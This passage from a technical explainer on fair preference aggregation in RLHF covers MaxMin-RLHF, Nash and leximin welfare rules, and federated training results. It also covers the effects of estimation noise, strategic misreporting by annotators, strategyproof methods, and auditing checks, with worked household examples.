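| Maximin, β = 0.1 | 31%, 38%, 31% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With β at 1, the minority stays well behind because catching up would require changing the model too much. Developers need some penalty for changing the model, since one that moves too far from the original can exploit errors in the reward model. But the penalty also preserves any bias the original model had, so the choice of β affects fairness.

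### What the MaxMin experiments showed

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In their simulated population, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The pooled model wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the maximin model wrote reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

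The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The clustering step sorted all the simulated users correctly by the fourth round. For one pair of groups, the researchers also measured how often a single pooled reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
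|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage has occurred by the time the ratio reaches 2:1, where the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly less accurately than chance.

GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's. Each cell gives the win rate under the first group's preferences, then under the second's. Where the groups differ in size, the second is the minority.

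| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Maximin improves the minority's rate by 10 to 15 points over pooling at 10:1, without lowering the majority's. But the maximin models seem to have been trained on evenly divided groups, so pooling at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that baseline, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that pooling lopsided data harms minorities than that maximin is the remedy.

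Wang and colleagues, who propose a rival method, also argue that training on competing objectives is unstable, and that fitting several reward models and running reinforcement learning on them takes a lot of resources. Their method combines models that developers have already trained for different preferences.

### Known parties and a choice of welfare rule

Sometimes the developer knows who made each comparison, for instance when three hospitals each supply data. For this case, Zhong and colleagues keep each party's comparisons separate and assume that the parties' rewards are different combinations of a few shared components. One party's comparisons then help to estimate another party's reward, while the two rewards can still differ.

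The method scores each possible policy by the least favourable rewards that fit the data reasonably well, then chooses the policy with the best score. This deliberate pessimism prevents the method from relying on an answer that looks good only because few people have judged it.

The score can be the average across parties, the Nash product, or the lowest party's value (maximin). The same accuracy guarantee applies to all three, so on this analysis maximin is no harder to learn than the average. A developer can learn the rewards first, compare what different rules would do, and then choose one.

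The Nash product needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't provide, so Zhong and colleagues add the same constant to every reward to make it positive. They acknowledge that the constant can affect which policy wins. Suppose one answer gives two parties (1, 0) and another gives (0.4, 0.4). The Nash product is higher for the second answer when the constant is 0.1, but higher for the first when it is 5. With either constant, the sum rule picks the first answer and maximin picks the second.

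A simulation with 24 parties in three clusters compared this method, using the Nash objective, with pooled reward models. The pooled models did worse, and more data didn't close the gap, because no single reward function could describe all three clusters. Giving each party equal weight in the pool didn't close it either. The Nash policies also came closer than the pooled policies to the best attainable average and the best attainable minimum. The simulation used no language model and had only three situations with nine actions each, and its true rewards had the shared structure that the method assumes.

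### Ranking policies instead of comparing rewards

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) avoid comparing the sizes of different people's rewards. The visit frequencies from the previous section that policies can achieve form a geometric shape, and a person's rank for a policy is the share of the shape's volume that is worse for that person. Voting rules can then use these ranks, as can a version of maximin that maximizes the lowest rank. Zhong and colleagues place this method among those that start from already specified rewards or policies.

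In the car example, a policy could give the car to Ana with probability p and otherwise to Ben. If Ana's learned reward for having the car is 10 and Ben's is 1, maximin over rewards sets 10p equal to 1 − p, so Ana gets the car about 9% of the time. Ana's rank for the policy is p and Ben's is 1 − p, whatever the rewards are, so maximin over ranks gives each of them the car half the time.

Ranks don't record how strongly people hold their preferences, which a designer may want to consider. If Ben needs the car for work and Ana merely likes driving, equal ranks still require giving each of them the car half the time. Ranks also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the assistant can hand Ana the keys in two equivalent ways. More of the possible policies now favour her, and equal ranks require giving her the car 71% of the time. Near-duplicate answers cause a similar problem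 for pooled reward models, and a language model can word the same answer in many ways.

*Maximal lotteries*, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, also don't use reward sizes. A maximal lottery chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing would beat it on average in a majority comparison. This handles cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But it gives minorities little protection. In this section's first example, 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so the lottery always chooses A.

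### A test with survey answers from many countries

Separate reward models also suit *federated* training, in which groups keep their data private and send only scores to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared ways to combine such scores. Each group was a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. A small Gemma model predicted how a typical group would answer multiple-choice questions, either by giving each option a probability or by ranking the options.

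The server trained the model on the average, lowest or highest of the countries' scores, or on an adaptive combination of them. The adaptive method gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far. A country whose past score is 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at 0.6. If the countries' scores are already similar, which the method defines loosely as a standard deviation of up to a third of the mean, the server takes the plain average.

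The next table gives the average score across countries on the ranking task, followed by the lowest country's score. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reward correct positions, with the top position counting most. The rows differ in the measure of agreement that the server used as a reward during training. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 0.50 on average and 0.41 for the lowest country.

| Training reward | Adaptive | Lowest | Average | Highest |
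|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct positions (Borda) | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.45 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.44 |

Training on the lowest score never produced the best result for the worst-served country, and it gave the lowest average in every row. Training on the highest score did at least as well for that country. Srewa and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method protects the worst-served group best. Their text gives the method's minimum in the first row as 0.61, but their table lists 0.61 as the method's average and shows a better minimum for plain averaging.

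Maximin did better in parts of the other task. When the server trained on the KL divergence between predicted and actual answers, using the lowest score gave the worst-served country a rank correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.29 for averaging and 0.18 for the adaptive method. Srewa and colleagues report no error bars and note that the survey may be relatively easy to fit to all groups at once. Where countries mostly agree, a better model helps all of them, so the choice of rule matters little.

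Training on the lowest score may also have done poorly because the server took the minimum separately for each question. This makes the objective an expected welfare, while MaxMin-RLHF compares group averages. Training on each question's minimum can reject predictions that would give every country a higher average score, as in the choice between the coin and the split day.

*APPA* (2026) describes a later adaptive method for federated training and tests it on three models. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of opinion questions, training on the lowest group score gave a minimum of 0.294 and an average of 0.434, while the adaptive method gave 0.285 and 0.499. A designer who scores results by a weighted sum of the minimum and the average would prefer training on the lowest score only if the minimum had at least 88% of the weight. The groups included Protestants, men and Southerners,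 so they overlap, and some people may be worse off than the lowest group score indicates.

### What leximin or an OWA would change

A brief search found no language-model systems from 2025 or 2026 that use leximin or a true OWA. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close. It transforms each score before averaging, because a plain average can't distinguish an answer with one terrible score from one with several slightly low scores. But the scores measure qualities of the text, not the interests of different people, and the transformation depends on each score's size, not its rank among the scores. The adaptive methods in federated training also give graded priority, but they base it on how far behind a group is. An OWA would give the last group the same extra weight whether it trailed by 0.01 or 0.1.

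Leximin would matter most when one group's score can't rise any further. Suppose a model gives three groups expected rewards of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.70, and no available model gets the first group above 0.30. Maximin ranks this model equal to one that gives 0.30, 0.31 and 0.70. The KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of whichever model is closer to the original, even if the second group does worse under it. MaxMin-RLHF's training rounds would keep targeting the first group, without raising its reward, as long as that reward stayed the lowest. Leximin would hold the first group at 0.30 and then raise the second. In practice, the developer would have to optimise in rounds with a small tolerance, because learned scores almost never tie exactly.

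An OWA would always take every group's reward into account. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a gain of 0.01 for the first group would no longer justify a loss of 0.10 for the second. The existing maximin procedure could maximise the OWA, because an OWA whose weights fall from the worst-off group to the best-off equals the lowest weighted average that any assignment of those weights to the groups can give. With three groups, there are six possible assignments. The developer can treat each one as an artificial group whose reward is the corresponding weighted average, and maximise the lowest of the six expected rewards.

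Training might also be steadier, since each update would draw on all the groups instead of switching from one to another. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model, and two groups with nearly equal scores could still keep swapping weights.

### Giving each user a different answer

If the majority in the first example could get answer A and the minority answer C, everyone would have a reward of 1, and there would be no need for a compromise rule. This is the better solution for much of what people ask a language model. For example, giving short replies to a person who prefers them doesn't make someone who likes long replies worse off.

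Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to handle conflicting preferences. A developer can train a model for each cluster of users and let people choose, or fit a small set of shared reward components and estimate each user's mixture of them from a few comparisons. The second approach makes individual tailoring practical, but it will still fit users poorly if their tastes lie outside the shared components. A system can also show several answers side by side, or pick one of its models at random for each reply. Random selection preserves variety over many replies, but it may give a person an unwelcome answer when the reply matters most to them.

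Personalisation has its own drawbacks. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that it narrows what people read and reinforces what they already think, and some researchers want to limit it. It can also satisfy the user while harming somebody else. If Ben asks the assistant for a message that will pressure Ana into giving up the car, the reply is tailored to Ben but also affects Ana.

Some answers have to be the same for everyone. A household needs one plan for the week, a committee needs one text for its joint statement, and a public agency may owe everybody the same advice about a rule. A developer also has to choose default behaviour for users about whom the system has no information, and decide which requests the system refuses no matter who asks. Personalisation can still help people state what they want in these cases, but somebody must choose a rule for combining their preferences.

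## Testing the choice for errors and false reports

The utilities that go into a rule are always estimates or reports. Estimates contain errors, and people who know how the rule works can misstate what they want. Both problems affect the sum rule differently from rules that protect the worst-off.

### Noise at the bottom of the list

Suppose ten people all have a true utility of 50, but the controller's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 34.6. With a hundred people, the lowest averages about 24.9. Maximin and leximin give priority to whoever has the lowest estimate, even though everyone is equally well off.

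The table shows the average score under four rules. Without errors, every score would be 50.

| Rule | 3 people | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (sum rule) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Single-parameter Gini, θ = 2 | 46.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Half average, half minimum | 45.8 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 33.8 |
| Maximin | 41.5 | 34.6 | 24.9 | 17.6 |

Under the sum rule, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average of a hundred estimates is typically off by 1 point. An OWA's error depends on how much weight a single position carries. The single-parameter Gini spreads its weight over the whole group, so its score stays less than 6 points too low no matter how large the group is. The mix of average and minimum always puts at least half the weight on one person, so its error keeps growing as the group grows.

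Noise distorts the choice when it lowers some actions' scores more than others, which happens when some estimates are noisier. Suppose a cluster's current schedule gives ten users 40 points each, with an error of 1 point per estimate, while a new schedule would give them 50 each, with an error of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 38.5 for the current schedule and 34.6 for the new one, so maximin keeps the current schedule nearly three times in four, although the new one is better for everybody. The sum rule almost always picks the new schedule, and the single-parameter Gini with θ = 2 picks it more than nine times in ten.

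Noise also affects who counts as worst-off. If ten people are equally well off, but one person's estimate has an error of 20 and the others' have an error of 5, the person with the noisier estimate ranks last about 36% of the time. The controller may then direct its effort to the person whose welfare is estimated least accurately.

### Reducing the effect of noise

One remedy is to *shrink* each estimate towards the group's mean, by more when the estimate is less reliable. If true utilities have a standard deviation of τ and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, the usual formula is

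new estimate = mean + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (old estimate − mean).

Suppose the mean is 50 and τ is 10. One user's estimate of 30, with an error of 20, moves up to 46, while another user's estimate of 35, with an error of 5, moves up only to 38. The second user now has the lower estimate and is probably the worse off of the two.

But shrinking estimates towards the mean can hide the people leximin should protect. When there is little data, someone with an unusual hardship looks the same as someone whose estimate is low by chance, and the formula raises both estimates. If an estimate is both low and uncertain, it is safer to collect more data on that person before deciding.

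Another remedy, similar to the method of Zhong and colleagues, is to replace each estimate with a pessimistic confidence bound. However, this makes poorly measured people look worse off. If the bound is two standard errors below the estimate, a person estimated at 50 with a standard error of 10 counts as 30, and so ranks below a person estimated at 35 with a standard error of 2, who counts as 31. A designer can avoid this by using the bounds only to rule out actions whose benefits are poorly supported, then ranking the remaining actions by shrunken estimates.

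The third remedy is to ignore differences within a set tolerance. The designer can measure each difference from the best action still available, which avoids the cycles that can arise when small differences between pairs of actions are ignored. With a tolerance of 3, the household keeps every plan whose lowest utility is at least 39, which leaves B, C and D. Their second-lowest utilities are 45, 60 and 42, so C wins. The tolerance should reflect the size of the errors. If the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 2.8.

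### What researchers have proved about learning

A controller can reduce its errors by gathering data, but it may treat people badly while it learns. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study a controller that doesn't know how its actions change the situation. It runs T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Its *regret* is the welfare it loses, over all episodes, by not using the best policy from the start. For both maximin and generalized Gini welfare of expected returns, they prove that regret grows no faster than

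H²S√(AT),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

Before each episode, the controller considers every set of transition probabilities that fits its data so far. It then follows the policy with the highest welfare under the most favourable set. If that set was too optimistic, the episode produces data that correct it.

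The bound doesn't depend on the number of people because only the largest individual error matters. If no person's predicted return is wrong by more than 2 points, neither the lowest return nor an OWA whose weights add up to 1 can be wrong by more than 2. This is consistent with the table above, where each person's estimate had its own error, because the largest of many separate errors grows with the group. Mandal and Gan assume that the controller knows everyone's rewards and is uncertain only about the environment, which is the same for everybody. They sketch an extension to unknown rewards in an appendix.

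The guarantee is also loose. With 20 states, four actions and ten steps, the bound on regret over T episodes is about 4,000√T. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret can't exceed 10T anyway, and the bound improves on that only after about 160,000 episodes. The lower limit for any learning method is only about 28√T, so better methods may exist.

For generalized Gini welfare, the planning step considers every possible ranking of the people, so its running time grows very quickly with the number of people. The linear program with levels and shortfalls would probably avoid this growth.

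If the same people take part in every episode, a weaker kind of regret may be more appropriate. It compares the best attainable minimum with the lowest *total* that anyone receives over all episodes. Suppose Ana gets the car in every odd episode and Ben in every even one. Standard regret rises by 0.5 each episode, because a coin toss would have given each of them an expected 0.5. The weaker regret is zero after an even number of episodes. Mandal and Gan prove a bound on the weaker regret for maximin that is smaller by a factor of H, as long as there aren't too many people relative to states and actions.

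Zhong and colleagues prove a similar result for learning rewards from comparisons. With M parties, n comparisons from each, d features and r shared reward components, the welfare loss is at most a constant times

C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n).

Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, and C measures how poorly the data cover the answers that the best policy would give. The same guarantee holds for the average, the Nash product and the minimum. Adding parties weakens it only slightly, because M increases only a logarithmic term and also spreads the error from learning the shared components over more parties.

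However, some rules may be easier to learn than others even when their upper limits are equal. The proof bounds each party's error separately, so it doesn't account for errors that cancel under the sum rule. C can also differ between rules, because each has its own best policy. Maximin may favour a compromise answer that annotators rarely saw. If parties supply unequal amounts of data, n is the smallest number of comparisons supplied by any party.

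The result also requires that rewards be linear in known features, that choices follow the standard formula, that parties differ enough to reveal the shared components, and that every comparison be labelled with the party that made it. It covers only policies that don't randomise, and it assumes honest answers.

More data can't remove every error. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same win rates can come from populations with different average rewards. Suppose everyone values the first of two answers 0.3 points above the second. Under the standard formula, the first wins 57% of comparisons. It also wins 57% if 70% of people prefer it by 1.5 points and 30% prefer the second by 5, but in that population the second answer's average reward is 0.45 points higher. A designer with only the win rates can't tell which answer the sum rule should pick.

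### When lying pays

Suppose Chi halves every number she reports. Her reported utilities under the four plans become 47.5, 45, 31 and 21.5, and the plans' lowest reported utilities become 10, 40, 31 and 21.5. The leximin choice changes from D to B, and Chi's true utility rises from 43 to 90.

Chi gains nothing by halving her numbers under the sum rule, which picks A whether or not she lies. Exaggerating helps under this rule. If Ana multiplies her numbers by ten, the totals become 285, 535, 522 and 505, so the choice moves from A to B and she gets 40 instead of 10. The same exaggeration would hurt her under leximin, which would choose A because she would no longer look badly off under it.

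| Rule | Honest choice | False report | New choice | Liar's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | D | Chi halves all her numbers | B | 43 → 90 |
| Sum rule | A | Ana multiplies hers by ten | B | 10 → 40 |
| OWA (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | B | Ben adds 5% to his | A | 45 → 90 |
| Nash product | B | Ben reports 20 for B and 30 for C | A | 45 → 90 |

The first three lies don't change the Nash product's choice, because that choice doesn't depend on anyone's units. Mandal and Gan show that the Nash product is essentially the only rule that has this kind of invariance and also satisfies Pareto, anonymity and continuity. But Ben can still lie by changing the ratios between his own numbers.

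**Fixed scales** have the same weakness. If the assistant rescales everyone's reports to run from 0 to 1, halving or multiplying a person's reports has no effect, and leximin picks C. But Chi can report 45 for C instead of 62. Her rescaled utility for C falls from 0.37 to 0.04, below Ben's 0.06 for B, so leximin picks B and she gets 90 instead of 62.

**Measured outcomes** are harder to fake than reports. An assistant that counts hours with the car doesn't need to ask Chi how she feels about them. But people can change their behaviour to influence the measure. If a scheduler gives priority to whichever laboratory has waited longest, a laboratory can submit jobs it doesn't need in order to lengthen its recorded wait. Measures work best when manipulating them would hurt a beneficiary more than the priority would help.

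### Rules that make honesty the best policy

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can do better by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the pessimistic method of Zhong and colleagues is strategyproof. They also prove that a single strategic annotator can make the pessimistic method's result almost arbitrarily bad when it maximises the average. In their example, one annotator disagrees with all the others and gains influence by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

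A method is strategyproof if honest reporting is always each person's best strategy. A strategyproof method for k people can guarantee at most 1/k of the best average welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. In the form used in the proof, a strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed person or always chooses between the same two alternatives. Average welfare can be low either way, because everyone else may want the opposite of what the fixed person wants, or both alternatives may be nearly worthless to everybody.

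If no utility is negative, picking a person at random and doing what they like best reaches this limit. Each person has a 1/k chance of being picked, and their favourite action is at least as good for them as the best joint action. In the household, this method chooses A with probability 2/3 and D with probability 1/3. The expected total is 172, or 88% of the maximum, so the result can be much better than the worst case. But Ana's expected utility is only 20.7, about half of what D would give her.

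Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding assumptions. Their method estimates how much each person values each feature of an answer, takes the median across people, and chooses a policy pessimistically. Suppose three people's weights on a feature are 2, 5 and 9. If the third person claims 90, the mean rises from 5.3 to 32.3, but the median stays at 5. The method requires that policies can adjust each feature independently, in which case the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

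The median doesn't help a designer who wants to protect the worst-off, since it ignores how far a minority is from everyone else. If the weights were 5, 5 and −100, the median would still be 5.

Other researchers use payments. In the classic scheme, each person pays the amount by which their report lowers everybody else's total. When Ana exaggerates under the sum rule, the total for Ben and Chi falls from 185 to 135, so she pays 50 for a gain of 30. The scheme requires utilities in units of money, and it works because each person does best when the total is highest. Leximin doesn't maximize the total, so the scheme doesn't carry over to it. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

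### Auditing the choice

An audit should start by printing each action's utilities from lowest to highest, with names attached. If the same value, such as 0, is the lowest for many actions, the program may be using it to fill in missing data. If one person is last under every action by a wide margin, the zero point of their utility scale may be wrong, they may be understating their utilities, or they may really be disadvantaged. The designer needs outside evidence to tell which. An OWA score above the plain average means that the program sorted the utilities from the wrong end or that the weights rise, since weights that fall from the worst-off person to the best-off can never give such a score.

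Next, compare each action with the best attainable minimum and the best attainable total.

| Action | Lowest utility, as a share of the best (42) | Total, as a share of the best (195) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 100% |
| B | 95% | 90% |
| C | 95% | 83% |
| D | 100% | 65% |

If leximin's choice is below 100% in the first column, or the sum rule's choice is below 100% in the second, the solver made an error or used a tolerance. A move that gains a little in the first column but loses a lot in the second, such as the move from C to D, is a reason to check whether the gain is larger than the likely error.

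The third check is to vary the scales and weights and see whether the choice changes. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the household's twelve numbers almost never changes the sum rule's choice. The OWA still picks B only about half the time, and leximin picks D about 40% of the time. The designer should also check how each change in the choice affects people. When leximin switches from D to C, Ana loses 2 points, but when the OWA switches from B to A, she loses 30. If changing one person's scale changes the choice, that person also has the most to gain from a false report.

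Fourth, the designer can check whether anyone is missing from the list. The utilities cover only listed people, so this requires comparing the list with other records, such as complaints or machine use that no listed account explains. The designer can also add a hypothetical badly off person and see whether the choice changes. For groups, a large gap between the average and the lowest member means that the average obscures how badly off somebody is. The list may also include invented beneficiaries. If an account has no activity of its own and its preferences always match another account's, somebody may have created it to gain influence.

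The final check compares realised outcomes with predictions. The outcomes need to be measured without relying on the beneficiaries' own reports, because Chi can halve her numbers after the action as easily as before it.

| Pattern in the records | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The predicted worst-off person turns out near the average, and it is someone different each time | Noise in the lowest estimate |
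| One person does better than their reports under every action, by a constant amount or factor | A wrong scale or understated reports |
| One person repeatedly gains less than they claimed they would | Exaggerated reports |
| The chosen action's total falls short of its prediction, while predictions for randomly chosen actions are right on average | Selecting the highest of many noisy totals |
| Everyone's average matches its prediction, but somebody gets nothing in each run | Averaging over chance first when the designer wanted fairness in every outcome |

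The fourth pattern can affect every rule, including the sum rule. If ten schedules each give ten people 50, and every estimate has an error of 10, the schedule with the highest estimated average appears to give about 54.9.

A designer can detect the first and fourth patterns before deployment by splitting the data in half. The designer uses one half to pick the action and identify the worst-off person, and the other half to estimate how that person and the group would fare. If everyone's true utility is 50, the second estimate for the supposed worst-off person averages 50, however low the first one was.
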